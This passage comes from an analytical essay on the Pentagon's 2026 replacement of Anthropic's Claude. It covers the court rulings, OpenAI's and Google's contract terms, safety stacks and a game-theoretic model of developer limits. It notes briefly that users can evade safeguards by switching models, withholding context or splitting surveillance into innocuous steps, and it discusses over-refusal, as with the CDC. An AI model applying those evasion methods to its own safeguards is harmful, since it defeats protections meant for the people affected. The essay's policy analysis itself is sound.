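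The Pentagon followed on 1 May with a wider set of agreements for classified networks, at first with seven firms. According to SiliconANGLE's *Pentagon inks AI procurement deals with seven companies, leaves out Anthropic* (2026), these included infrastructure companies and Reflection AI, which had not yet announced a commercial product. The only obvious candidates to replace Claude were OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, which had acquired Grok by merging with xAI.

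Five weeks later, the Pentagon was still testing models from these three developers as replacements on its classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). The military was probably using at least one of them in operations by mid-June, since Cumhuriyet's *ABD ordusunun İran saldırılarında Grok kullandığı iddia edildi* (2026) reported a senior Pentagon official's claim that the military had used Grok in strikes on Iran.

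Michael gave his estimate of about 90 per cent on 10 September. He added that the Maven work had moved "months ago" and that he expected to finish by the end of the month.

| Date in 2026 | Days after the refusal | State of the replacement |
|---|---|---|
| 27 February | 1 | OpenAI and the Pentagon reach an agreement |
| 17 March | 19 | Work on Iran is more than a month away from starting to move |
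| 1 May | 64 | Seven firms have agreements for classified networks |
| 8 June | 102 | The Pentagon is still testing replacements on classified systems |
| 10 September | 196 | About 90 per cent of classified work has moved, including Maven |

The Pentagon missed its own deadline for removing Anthropic's products. In early March, its chief information officer had given all its components 180 days to do so, which ran out at the start of September. A delay of a few weeks is normal for a large government computing project, but the Defense Secretary had publicly staked his authority on this change.

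Civilian agencies acted much faster. The government's personnel office blocked Claude on the day of Trump's order, and the Treasury had removed it by the end of the following week. But blocking a product takes far less work than replacing it, and the health department told its staff to look for alternatives only as it was shutting Claude off. An agency that uses a chatbot mostly for drafting can manage without one for a while, but a command in the middle of a bombing campaign is less likely to accept a gap in its targeting software.

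Within days, ten defence contractors backed by the investment firm J2 Ventures had also stopped using Claude for defence work and were switching to other services, according to Capital Brief's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic*. They risked losing their own contracts if they read the order too loosely, and most had probably built much less around Claude than Palantir had.

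Much of the time spent replacing Claude may reflect the ordinary pace of Pentagon approvals, which would slow down any successor in any dispute. When the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil in December 2025, officials said that ChatGPT and Grok would soon join Google's Gemini there. Both arrived on 31 August 2026, Vincent reported. That took almost nine months, despite Hegseth's 30-day target for new models, even though neither developer was in a dispute with the Pentagon and the platform handles only unclassified work.

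### Were the new models as good?

In September, Michael said the change had "been great". He told reporters that military users of Maven liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better than Anthropic" and found Grok much faster than either.

Michael had led the negotiations with Anthropic and written the memo that justified its designation, so he had good reason to praise the replacements. He was also comparing new versions of ChatGPT with a version of Claude that was probably several months old. A deployed Claude model does not change, so the Pentagon could get a better one only by testing and installing a newer model from Anthropic, which it had little reason to do while removing the company's products. Users may well have preferred ChatGPT because it was newer. For the Pentagon, that would still be a successful replacement, since competing developers release better models every few months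 and a replacement that is worse than the old model in February can be better by summer.

Another official, who pays for Claude at home, told Vincent they can do in 20 minutes there what takes four hours on government systems. But the official blamed GenAI.mil's missing features more than its models. The platform offered no way to build agents or connect the model to an email inbox, so Claude might have been just as slow to use there.

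The strongest evidence that the new suppliers could not do everything is that the government wanted another Anthropic model. In April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which was so good at finding unknown software flaws that the company did not release it to the public. News reports that Anthropic filed in court indicated that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun using it. SiliconANGLE also reported that the Pentagon was using Mythos despite the ban. On 17 April, Amodei met senior White House officials to discuss working together on the model. The government evidently did not think any competitor could match Mythos at finding software flaws.

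Premise 1 was therefore true for most of the Pentagon's work and probably false for some of it. A developer with an ability nobody else can match has a real chance of preventing a harmful use by refusing, but only until a competitor catches up.

### A slow replacement without a gap in service

The Pentagon could keep using Claude while it looked for another model. On 5 March, the day after Anthropic received its designation letter, Amodei (2026) promised in *Where things stand with the Department of War* to supply Claude "at nominal cost", with support from Anthropic's engineers, for as long as the transition took and the government allowed. He said his most important priority was that troops should not lose "important tools in the middle of major combat operations".

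Anthropic had little freedom to do otherwise. Trump had threatened it with "major civil and criminal consequences" if it was unhelpful during the phase-out, and Hegseth had announced that the company *would* continue to provide its services for up to six months. Anthropic also had no technical means of switching Claude off. Once it has provided a model to the military or a main contractor for use on the Pentagon's systems, it cannot see users' prompts, alter the model or shut it down. Christensen says such a model is closer to a shipment of rifles than to troops that a state can recall. Anthropic could have withheld its engineers and future versions, but the copies of Claude already in place would have kept working.

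Even a complete cut-off might not have changed the result of the first section's test. With that section's example harms of 100 and 70 units, and a replacement certain to come, refusing does less harm only if the delay takes up more than 30 per cent of the contract period. Suppose Claude had stopped working on 27 February and the work had moved steadily to other models between mid-April and the end of September. The average task would have waited a little over four months, which is about 18 per cent of a two-year contract, or 26 per cent of the time left on Anthropic's own contract. Both figures are below 30 per cent, so supplying still does less harm, and with the handover the actual delay was close to zero.

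These harms are invented, and assuming they occur at an even pace hides the effect of timing. The war with Iran began the day after OpenAI's deal, so a gap in the first weeks would have mattered far more than one in August. Whether an early gap would have prevented or caused harm depends on one's view of the war and of what Claude was doing in it. Amodei clearly thought it would have caused harm.

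Anthropic's red lines were mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The company had never agreed to supply Claude for either, so a competitor had no existing work to take over. If the Pentagon wanted to use AI for either purpose, it had to wait for another model or break its agreement with Anthropic. The wait may have been very short, because Grok was already approved. But the Pentagon may have had no such plans. Michael said at the time that federal law and Pentagon policy already ruled out both uses, and added that "you have to trust your military to do the right thing".

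So the refusal may have delayed some harmful surveillance for months, or it may have made no difference because no one had planned any. The 90 per cent figure covers all classified work, nearly all of which Anthropic was happy to do, so we can't infer anything from it about the uses Anthropic had refused.

### Two designations and two courts

Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws, a label that bars a company's products from defence contracts. Fortune (2026) called the designation unprecedented, and Amodei wrote that the government had never before applied the label to an American company. Anthropic challenged both designations on 9 March, and courts have since reached opposite conclusions.

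The older law, section 3252 of Title 10 of the US Code, covers the risk that "an adversary may sabotage" or otherwise subvert a national security system. On 26 March Judge Rita Lin in California suspended the designation under this law, and on 27 August she ruled that it was unlawful. She found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising its views, had given the company no chance to respond beforehand and had acted arbitrarily. Almost all of the government's reasoning was in a four-page memo by Michael. Government lawyers conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are hard to inspect, and argued instead that they could not trust Anthropic.

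Only the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, can hear challenges under the newer law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. On 8 April that court declined to suspend the designation while it considered the case. Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* quoted the court as weighing "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing military procurement during a war. Because the second designation stayed in force, the Pentagon could keep removing Claude despite Lin's ruling.

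On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld this designation by two votes to one. The majority said the Pentagon had "ample support" for finding a national security risk, according to Stanciuc's *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (2026). The 2018 law covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product to deny its function, and the majority held that it applies even if that person has no bad motive. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

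| | Title 10, section 3252 | 2018 supply chain law |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court, Northern California | D.C. Circuit |
| Risk covered | Sabotage or subversion by "an adversary" | Manipulation by "any person" |
| First ruling | 26 March: designation suspended | 8 April: designation stays in force |
| Main ruling | 27 August: unlawful | 25 September: upheld, 2–1 |

The courts also disagreed about how much control Anthropic has over Claude. Michael had warned that the company might disable or alter the model during a military operation. He cited an Anthropic executive who had asked a contractor about Claude's role in an operation abroad, apparently the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. Lin noted that Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use, and that the company cannot access a model once it is deployed. The D.C.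 Circuit said that Anthropic still shapes each new version through training, and that the Pentagon cannot use AI "trapped in amber". Lin is right about the model in use today, but the appeals court's point concerns later versions and would apply to any developer that trains its own models.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The court had not decided on the request by mid-November, according to the case history in Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse wrote on 20 November in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably agree to hear it, because it had reversed smaller panels' rulings in favour of the executive branch in three major cases since 2018.

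Neither side's victory in court changes premise 1. Lin stressed that the Pentagon is free to choose its AI vendor, so even a complete win for Anthropic would not oblige the Pentagon to buy Claude on Anthropic's terms. But the D.C. Circuit's ruling affects the replacement supplier. In dissent, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson warned that Anthropic's expected replacement would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same designation. If training a model to refuse certain tasks counts as "manipulating" it, OpenAI's safety stack may be open to the same objection as Claude's restrictions.

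This weakens the lesser-harm version of the replacement argument. A developer that signs to keep its limits in the system can now keep them only as long as the Defense Secretary tolerates them, and it has more to lose in a dispute after signing than before. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business (Federal Times, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). A developer that expects to give in to such pressure should not count on its limits when estimating how much harm signing would prevent.

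### Would the next refusal go the same way?

The Pentagon took six months to move most of its work off Claude, but it would probably replace another developer faster. Most of the delay in 2026 came from moving work that the military had built around a single model, and it has since put models from several developers on its classified networks. If OpenAI refused a request next year, officials might only need to switch to Grok or Gemini. Replacing a developer could still take as long as it did in 2026 if that developer's model were again far ahead.

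The dispute also attracted new suppliers. Stone (2026), in *Pentagon's ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals*, reported that generals and investors were suddenly calling young defence companies such as Smack Technologies, which had 19 employees. A company of that size cannot do everything a frontier developer can, but it may be able to take over a narrow task, which is often what a developer wants to refuse. Anthropic's refusal may therefore have made it easier for the Pentagon to replace the next company that refuses. A developer thinking about future disputes should weigh this drawback against any good its example does.

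The Pentagon could replace Anthropic more easily than another buyer might replace its supplier. Three competitors already held Pentagon contracts, one of them had accepted the disputed terms before Anthropic refused, and Anthropic helped with the changeover. A smaller country's defence ministry might have only one domestic developer, or none. The case also does not show how the Pentagon would have managed if OpenAI had refused too on 27 February. People familiar with the matter did not regard the only other model then cleared for classified work as a full substitute.

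The quarrel was also unusually personal. Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company", and Michael called Amodei a liar with a "God complex". At OpenAI's staff meeting on 27 February, one of its national security officials said Anthropic's relationship with the Pentagon had broken down because Amodei had offended the department's leaders, partly through his blog posts. Altman told the same meeting that the government was willing to put OpenAI's red lines in the contract, and Goldman thought them essentially the same as Anthropic's. If Lin is right that the government was retaliating against a critic, a developer on better terms with the administration might have kept both its limits and its contract, and the Pentagon would not have needed a replacement. But any developer that insists on the same contract wording can expect the same treatment if, as the D.C. Circuit thought, the government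 acted because of the disputed term.

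## Does a more scrupulous supplier change how the military uses AI?

Other developers' models have taken over most of Claude's classified work, and nobody outside the government can say whether the Pentagon now uses AI more harmfully than before. Premise 2 of the replacement argument, that the replacement supplier would do more harm, is true only if a supplier's scruples affect what soldiers and analysts do with its model. A supplier can try to influence that use in four ways: writing limits into the contract, building them into the safety stack, sending its own staff to work alongside the users, and threatening to withdraw.

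### What the contracts allow

A contract clause that bans a use of AI works mostly through the customer's own lawyers. Officials who know about the ban may never ask for that use, and if they do, a government lawyer may stop them. A supplier that discovers a breach can complain, sue or end the contract. The clause fails if its wording still allows the use, or if the supplier never learns of the breach.

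According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic's policy for military users allowed some uses that it forbids to the public, including offensive cyber operations, but always banned lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In talks over a new contract, the Pentagon was willing to promise human oversight and to keep the ability to override or disable the system "as appropriate", but Anthropic's lawyers thought this phrase would let the Pentagon decide when the promise applied. The blogger thezvi, relying partly on private sources, wrote in *A Tale of Three Contracts* that the Pentagon eventually offered to drop most uses of the phrase but insisted on being able to analyse large amounts of third-party and public data on Americans.

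OpenAI accepted "all lawful purposes". It says its contract still protects three red lines: Anthropic's two and a ban on high-stakes automated decisions, such as "social credit" systems. But the clauses it published on 28 February mostly restate existing rules. OpenAI's model may not independently direct autonomous weapons where the law or "Department policy requires human control". The Pentagon writes that policy, so it largely decides when this ban applies. The model also may not be used for "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information "as consistent with these authorities", meaning the surveillance laws and directives that the clause lists. Anthropic was worried about surveillance that these laws allow, and a promise to obey them doesn't prevent it.

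OpenAI replies that its contract refers to the laws and policies as they stood when it signed, so the government can't loosen the limits by changing them. Almost all the legal opinions thezvi had seen rejected this reading. It is more plausible for the weapons clause, presumably because that clause cites the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons by its date, 25 January 2023, while the surveillance clause only names the relevant laws. Even if OpenAI is right, holding the government to those laws would not stop it from analysing location data it has bought, because that was already legal.

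On 2 March OpenAI announced new language that directly addresses this problem. Under it, the model "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals". The Pentagon "understands" this to rule out deliberate tracking, surveillance or monitoring of Americans, including with personal data bought from companies. It also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement. On its face, this covers the example Amodei gave when he refused the Pentagon's terms.

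Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the US Army quoted by thezvi, thought the new language would be a real improvement if officials applied it in good faith. He also imagined how an "evil" Pentagon lawyer might get around it. The lawyer could say that "surveillance" has a technical meaning in the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which the clause mentions, and that this meaning covers intercepting messages but not analysing purchased records. The lawyer could also say that "tracking" and "monitoring" suggest following somebody over time, so a single search for everyone whose phone was near a certain street on a certain day might be neither. The first argument looks weak because the clause mentions purchased data. The second is harder to answer, and it matters more for AI because a capable model can extract a lot of information from one search.

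Outsiders can't judge how the rest of the contract affects these clauses. The Intercept (2026) asked OpenAI for specific contract language in March and received only links to Altman's earlier statements.

Google's agreement followed in late April. eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’* quotes its main clause, which The Information first reported. Under this clause, the model "should not be used" for mass surveillance inside the United States or for autonomous weapons without "appropriate human oversight and control". "Should not" is weaker than the "shall not" in OpenAI's added language. The oversight condition may apply to surveillance as well as weapons, in which case the clause permits mass surveillance of Americans as long as people supervise it. Google has no right to "control or veto" the government's lawful operational decisions.

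Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, said Google's deal with the Pentagon contained "aspirational language with no legal restrictions", according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that he had spent two months trying to prevent the deal. Google defended the deal in a statement quoted by Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal*, saying that giving the government access to its commercial models on standard industry terms is a responsible approach.

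| Developer | Uses allowed | Limits on surveillance and weapons | Control of the safety stack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (the terms it wanted) | Lawful uses with two exceptions | Bans on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons | Anthropic trains the model but cannot see or block its use |
| OpenAI | All lawful purposes | Clauses tied to existing law, plus the language of 2 March | OpenAI claims "full discretion" |
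| Google | All lawful purposes | Neither "should" happen without human oversight | Google helps adjust it when the government asks |
| xAI | All lawful purposes | Not public | Not public |

The same two companies can rank differently on surveillance and on drones, so a firm that predicts a less scrupulous replacement has to say which use it has in mind. Google looks less careful than OpenAI in this table, but in February it left a Pentagon contest to develop voice-controlled drone swarms after an internal ethics review, Tom's Hardware reported. OpenAI's open-source models were part of what appears to be the same contest. OpenAI said this use would have to comply with its usage policy. Shoker, who led OpenAI's geopolitics team for about three years, argues in *A Few Observations on AI Companies and Their Military Usage Policies* that the policy can be read as allowing or forbidding it. If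 a model turns a commander's speech into instructions for drones, one reader will say that it helps build a weapon, and another that it only processes speech. Shoker thinks developers keep their military policies vague on purpose so that their leaders have more options.

### What the safety stack can stop

A developer's safety stack can prevent uses that a contract clause only forbids. The developer can train its model to refuse harmful requests, and it can run classifiers, which are separate programs that flag or block harmful requests and answers. Neither method depends on an official's good faith, so a supplier with a strong stack might make a difference even if its contract is weak.

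Anthropic had only part of such a stack on military networks. Classifiers can intervene during use of the commercial version of Claude, but on Claude Gov, the version for national security customers, the monitoring software recorded a risk score for each prompt and could not block anything. Anthropic could not see the scores. The court called the company's usage policy for the Pentagon "a purely contractual limit". thezvi had earlier written that Claude Gov had classifiers that could refuse requests and engineers who could monitor queries. The court's version is more reliable because it rests on sworn evidence that the government did not rebut, though that evidence came from Anthropic when the company wanted to prove that it had no control over the model.

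The court's findings about monitoring suggest that OpenAI was at least partly right to accuse Anthropic of relying mainly on usage policies. Anthropic had also changed how readily its model refused. In its complaint against the Pentagon, quoted in Nossel's *Anthropic, the Pentagon, and Claude's Split Personality*, the company described the military version as "less prone to refuse" requests that it would forbid to civilians.

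OpenAI's design gives the supplier more control, at least on paper. It provides its models to the Pentagon only through the cloud, so they don't run on a drone or a soldier's device. OpenAI runs the safety stack itself, and says this lets it update its classifiers and "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines. It also argues that fully autonomous weapons would need a model on the weapon, which its contract doesn't allow. But Anthropic reportedly thought this restriction changed nothing, because the military would run a model for autonomous weapons in the cloud anyway. A model on a distant server can choose targets and send them to a weapon for as long as the connection holds. The restriction also doesn't limit OpenAI's open-source models, which anyone can download and run without the company's classifiers.

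An official could get past even well-designed safeguards, most easily by trying another developer's model. An analyst can also leave out context when giving a model data. A list of phone locations alone may not show whether the phones belong to foreign agents or to people at a demonstration in Ohio. If the analyst divides the work into small steps, such as cleaning the data, matching names and drawing a map, no single step has to look like mass surveillance.

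The customer may also have a right to weaker safeguards. 9to5Google reported that Google agreed to "assist in adjusting its AI safety settings and filters" at the government's request. OpenAI kept control of its settings, but some people involved in Anthropic's negotiations apparently believed that a contract for all lawful uses would make it illegal to design a model to refuse lawful requests. If that is correct, the words "all lawful purposes" could override the safety stack as well as the contract's other limits. OpenAI's 2 March language would then be valuable despite its loopholes, because it would give the company a contractual basis for making its model refuse domestic surveillance.

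### "Minimal refusal rates"

The phrase "minimal refusal rates" comes from a version of OpenAI's contract, labelled P00003, that The Intercept obtained through its lawsuit. That version required OpenAI to deliver tests and refinements of "OpenAI Mission Models", defined as models that are "designed for national security use cases and have minimal refusal rates". Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, thought this probably meant "little or no safeguards".

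Some evidence casts doubt on OpenAI's account that this was a draft and that the company rejected the phrase. The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and none of the papers it received is marked as a draft. In a separate paper dated 6 February, OpenAI and the government both agreed to an expanded version labelled P00003. When The Intercept asked whether the version with the phrase was final, a government lawyer confirmed that it was. Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer told The Intercept to disregard the confirmation, and some days later said the document was not the final version. But agencies do sometimes release the wrong file, and drafts of one amendment can easily share a label. The Pentagon has promised to release the correct document, which could settle the matter.

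The 27 February contract has a section with the same heading about mission models, but the government blacked out all of its text. So even if OpenAI did reject the phrase, the public can't see what replaced it.

A low refusal rate also doesn't necessarily mean that the developer was careless. The public version of ChatGPT refuses to rank enemy fighters for drone strikes, and no armed force would buy a targeting assistant that did the same. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, had trouble with the commercial version of Claude because it refused some of the agency's requests. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix this, and nobody seems to have thought that the refusals had made anyone safer. Premise 2 depends on whether a military model still refuses the few things that its developer has promised to prevent. The model's overall refusal rate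 doesn't show this, whether it is one request in ten thousand or one in ten.

### Engineers alongside the users

A supplier's engineers may notice things that a classifier would miss. If an engineer helps a command connect a model to its databases, she learns where the data come from and what the officers want to do with them. She can advise against a bad use before anyone builds it, or warn her employer. OpenAI says that engineers with security clearances will help the government and that cleared safety researchers will be "in the loop".

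According to The Intercept's account of the contract papers, these engineers are there to help government employees install and use the system, and the Pentagon can send them to "warfighting support settings". An engineer in this role can prevent mistakes, but her main job is to make the system work. She may be unable to tell her own managers what she has seen if they lack the necessary clearance.

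The same contract has a section called "System Oversight", which the government blacked out completely. The title could equally refer to OpenAI checking how the Pentagon uses its models or to the Pentagon checking OpenAI's system. The released papers on xAI's and Google's agreements have no such section, but this doesn't show that OpenAI was more careful. The proper comparison would be with those companies' contracts for classified networks, which the government had not yet released.

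A supplier can also advise the Pentagon through more formal channels. Under their 2025 contracts, all four developers may receive briefings on military missions, threats and plans for adopting AI, and they agreed to comment on the Pentagon's AI strategy. OpenAI also expects to join a working group on new capabilities and privacy with other developers and Pentagon officials. These meetings may well influence the military's decisions about where to use AI and how to test it, but there is no public example yet of them changing a decision.

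Altman told OpenAI's staff on 3 March that operational decisions were not theirs to make, NDTV reported. He said the Pentagon would listen to the company's technical expertise but did not want its opinions on whether particular military actions were good ideas. Anthropic took a similar position two days later, writing that it had never believed a private company should take part in operational decisions and that its two exceptions concerned broad areas of use.

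A supplier's technical advice can still save lives. If a developer knows its model often mistakes ambulances for military trucks in poor light, officers trying to hit the right targets will want to know. A more careful supplier might find more of these faults and report them sooner. This may be the best reason to think its presence matters, and it doesn't require the supplier to veto anything. But such advice does little to prevent deliberate abuse, because the model is then doing exactly what the user wants.

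A supplier that asks how the military is using its model also takes a risk. One of the Pentagon's complaints against Anthropic was that an executive had asked a contractor about Claude's part in an operation. Another concerned a December 2025 meeting where, according to a court declaration by Emil Michael, Anthropic's leaders told him that officials would have to call the company in real time for an exception to a red line. He had earlier described this as demanding "an approval role in the operational decision chain". Anthropic may have meant to be flexible, since the alternative was a ban without exceptions. The Pentagon used both the question and the offer as reasons to treat Anthropic as a security risk, which gives its competitors a motive to ask less.

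### The threat to withdraw

Any supplier can threaten to leave if the customer breaks the rules. OpenAI says it could terminate its contract if the government violated the terms, though it doesn't expect that to happen. The threat may work if the supplier can detect the violation and the customer would be worse off without the product. It might even work unspoken, since officials who depend on one model have a reason to keep its maker happy.

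This sort of influence conflicts with premise 1. If another supplier can quickly take over the work, the Pentagon loses very little by ignoring the first supplier's threat to withdraw, even if that supplier then leaves. A supplier that is hard to replace has a much stronger threat, but it can't say the work would go ahead without it. The lesser-harm version of the replacement argument therefore can't rely much on the threat to withdraw. It has to rely on limits that still work when the customer could easily replace the supplier, and the customer can always demand that the supplier remove them.

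Before 2026 the Pentagon relied on Claude for its classified work, so Anthropic's threat was about as strong as such a threat can be. The Pentagon still chose to switch. According to Vincent, Michael told reporters in September that his "number one idea" was now to have several models, because the leading developer changes so often. Having several models will weaken the next supplier's threat, whatever the Pentagon's reasons.

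Being able to carry out the threat can also count against a supplier. Anthropic told the federal appeals court in Washington that it had no "kill switch" for a deployed model, according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026). The majority still worried about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail, according to a Reuters report in Defense News. If the ruling survives Anthropic's request for a rehearing, OpenAI's cloud service could be more vulnerable than Claude was, because a company that runs its own model can switch it off. That ability makes OpenAI's limits more credible, but it would then also make it easier for a future Defense Secretary to call the company a risk.

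A supplier has a weaker form of the same power when it releases new versions, because it could in principle make each one a little stricter. In April the appeals court noted that the Pentagon relied on Anthropic for regular updates and that Claude had built-in safeguards against uses the company considered harmful (quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026). But the Pentagon and its cloud providers test every new Claude model before approving it, without Anthropic's supervision. If a new version refused too much, the Pentagon could keep the old one until it found another supplier.

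### What Claude did in Iran

For more than a year before the dispute, a developer with unusually strict rules supplied the Pentagon's most sensitive AI. It is hard to tell from its record what difference a scrupulous supplier makes, because so little of that record is public.

Claude mostly turned large amounts of raw data into readable intelligence. It was not connected to systems that could fire a weapon, according to Scientific American. It could still affect whom the military attacked. The Intercept cites a Wall Street Journal report that US Central Command used Anthropic's models in the bombing of Iran for tasks including "target identification". In the first 24 hours, the Pentagon struck 1,000 targets with the help of a platform that ran Claude, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s CEO says he doesn’t know if Claude was used* (2026).

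On the first day of the war, 28 February, a missile strike killed an estimated 120 children at an elementary school in Minab, Iran. In June a Bloomberg interviewer asked Amodei whether Claude had played a part in it. He called the strike "a really terrible thing to happen" and said he did not know. But he said it had not violated Anthropic's red lines, because "a human made that final call, not Claude", as Amnesty International USA quoted him.

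Amodei's two answers are hard to reconcile. Anthropic could not see the military's prompts, so he presumably relied on the Pentagon's statements or its general rules when he said that a human had made the decision. If an officer had approved a machine's list without reading it, Anthropic would have had no way to find out. A thousand strikes in a day averages one every 86 seconds. Many teams probably shared the work, so each may have had much longer per strike. But Axios reported that Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for AI rules, warns that a human operator without at least a few seconds to think can become a "rubber-stamping function".

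Even a supplier with perfect information would have had no grounds to object under Anthropic's rules. Those rules prohibited using Claude in weapons that choose and attack targets with no human involved, but allowed it to help people choose targets. Nobody has established that Claude helped select the school, but if it did, the strike was a kind of harm that Anthropic's limits were not designed to prevent. A less scrupulous supplier's model might have made the same mistake, made a worse one, or avoided it.

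There is also no publicly known case of Claude refusing a harmful military request. The closest cases are the refusals at the public health agency, which involved a different version of the model. Officials may have respected the red lines and never asked Claude to cross them, which would support premise 2. They may never have wanted to cross them, as Michael suggested, in which case the limits were harmless but useless. Or they may have crossed them without Anthropic noticing, which would mean the limits had failed. Amodei wrote that, to Anthropic's knowledge, the two exceptions had not been a barrier to the military's adoption of Claude, which is consistent with all three possibilities.

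By June, the Pentagon had still not released its investigation of the strike, and the Senate Armed Services Committee voted to limit Hegseth's travel funds until he releases it. The only comparable thing a supplier can withhold is its product.

### Did OpenAI gain influence by signing?

The best example of a supplier's influence from inside is the amendment of 2 March. Three days after signing, OpenAI obtained a limit on the use of purchased data that American law doesn't contain. If thezvi's sources are right, the Pentagon had insisted on being able to analyse such data in its talks with Anthropic only days earlier. Only a company the Pentagon was willing to deal with could have secured this change. A supporter of supplying the military can reasonably say that OpenAI did more for Americans' privacy with this one amendment than it could have by staying away.

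But OpenAI asked for the amendment under pressure. Some of its employees had protested, and the number of people uninstalling its app had risen by nearly 300 per cent, Nossel writes. Altman admitted that the hasty deal looked "opportunistic and sloppy". Anthropic's refusal had also made the use of purchased data a public issue and left the Pentagon in need of a new supplier in the first days of a war. OpenAI would probably not have gained the same concession in a quiet year with Claude still in service. So the amendment is at least as good an example of what refusing a contract can achieve as of what accepting one can.

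The concession may also have been smaller than it looked. Axios' sources said on 3 March that the revised agreement had not yet been formally signed, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI revises Pentagon contract to address surveillance concerns* (2026). OpenAI has since said that its signed agreement reflects its red lines. But the Pentagon may have accepted the new wording because its lawyers read it as Carson's imaginary lawyer did, and outsiders cannot check how they apply it.

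Google's agreement suggests that OpenAI's influence did not last, or at least did not spread to the next supplier. OpenAI had asked the Pentagon to offer its terms to every developer, but two months later Google signed a contract that was reportedly more permissive. Perhaps the Pentagon was less desperate by then, or Google did not ask for stricter terms.

OpenAI will probably be somewhat more careful than Google about domestic surveillance. Both may be more careful than xAI, but too little is known about xAI's terms to be sure. For the rest of the Pentagon's work, the difference is probably small, because all these companies allow it and none of them decides how the military carries it out.

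The first section's example assumed that the careful firm would do 70 units of harm where its replacement would do 100. Suppose that uses beyond the red lines account for 20 of the replacement's 100 units, and that the careful firm's limits stop half of them. These numbers are also invented, but they seem generous, since there are many ways around the limits. The careful firm then does 90 units of harm. With a 0.9 chance that a replacement takes over immediately, refusing also leads to an expected 90 units, so signing doesn't reduce expected harm. To get down to 70, the firm would have to prevent another 20 units of harm in the work that its rules allow, for example by finding faults that would otherwise get the wrong people killed. Evidence that its models make fewer deadly mistakes than competitors' models would therefore support a developer's lesser-harm argument better than another red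 line would. The developer would also have to show that the military doesn't simply use the better model to strike more targets.

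## What happens when every developer reasons this way?

A developer that uses the replacement argument treats its competitors' behaviour as a fact to forecast, but those competitors may be making the same forecast about it. Suppose two developers each believe, as in the first section's example, that they would do 70 units of harm and the other would do 100. If they ignore delay and side effects, each should sign only if it thinks the other is more than 70 per cent likely to sign. If both put that chance at 90 per cent, both sign, and each can cite the other's signature as proof that it was right. If both put it at 50 per cent, each expects to do 70 units of harm by signing and to allow 50 by refusing, so both refuse and the work does no harm.

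The customer, the models and the firms' values are the same in both cases, and only the firms' expectations of each other differ. If the firms measure care in the same way, at least one of them is also wrong about which is more careful.

Each time a developer accepts a contract, the argument becomes more persuasive to the next developer, and the buyer loses less when any other developer refuses. These effects belong in s, the term in the first section's inequality for the harm that accepting causes elsewhere.

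### What a signed substitute does for the buyer

A buyer can bargain harder if it has an alternative. Suppose a model is worth 100 points to the Pentagon without limits and 90 with its developer's red lines (these figures are invented too). If nobody else can do the work, the Pentagon should accept the red lines, because 90 is better than nothing. A substitute worth 60 doesn't change that. But if the substitute is worth 95, the Pentagon can tell the developer to drop its red lines or lose the work.

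In February 2026 xAI accepted the Pentagon's terms, Hegseth told Amodei that he had other vendors, and OpenAI signed the day after Anthropic refused. OpenAI's deal probably weakened Anthropic's position more than xAI's, because Grok was not seen as a full substitute for Claude. In the talks that followed, Anthropic was asking the Pentagon for an exception, and the Pentagon could name a comparable company willing to accept "all lawful purposes".

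A buyer can't escape a limit by switching to a supplier that insists on the same one, so the first contract with good limits could set a minimum for other suppliers. OpenAI's contract did not set one, if the reports that Google's contract is looser are right.

OpenAI and Anthropic had once been in the opposite positions. Altman said in his question session on X that OpenAI had long planned to do "non-classified work only", as quoted by Slashdot. *OpenAI said 'Yes' where Anthropic said 'No'* (Panda, 2026) quotes him as adding, "We have said no to previous deals in a classified setting that Anthropic took." Anthropic was therefore the replacement supplier when OpenAI declined, as OpenAI later was when Anthropic refused, and the Pentagon got a frontier model both times. The earlier episode is poor evidence that replacements are less scrupulous, since Anthropic brought its two red lines with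 it. OpenAI may have declined on principle, or because classified work was a lot of trouble for little money.

### A game with two developers

A simple game shows when a developer should keep its limits. Two developers, A and B, each decide whether to hold their limits or yield to the customer. Their payoffs, which are again invented, cover everything they care about, including money, reputation and the harm done. If both hold, the customer has to accept the limits and each gets 3. If only one yields, it wins the contract and gets 2, while the other gets 0 because it has lost the contract without preventing the harm. If both yield, they share the work without limits and each gets 1.

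| | B holds | B yields |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 2 |
| **A yields** | A gets 2, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

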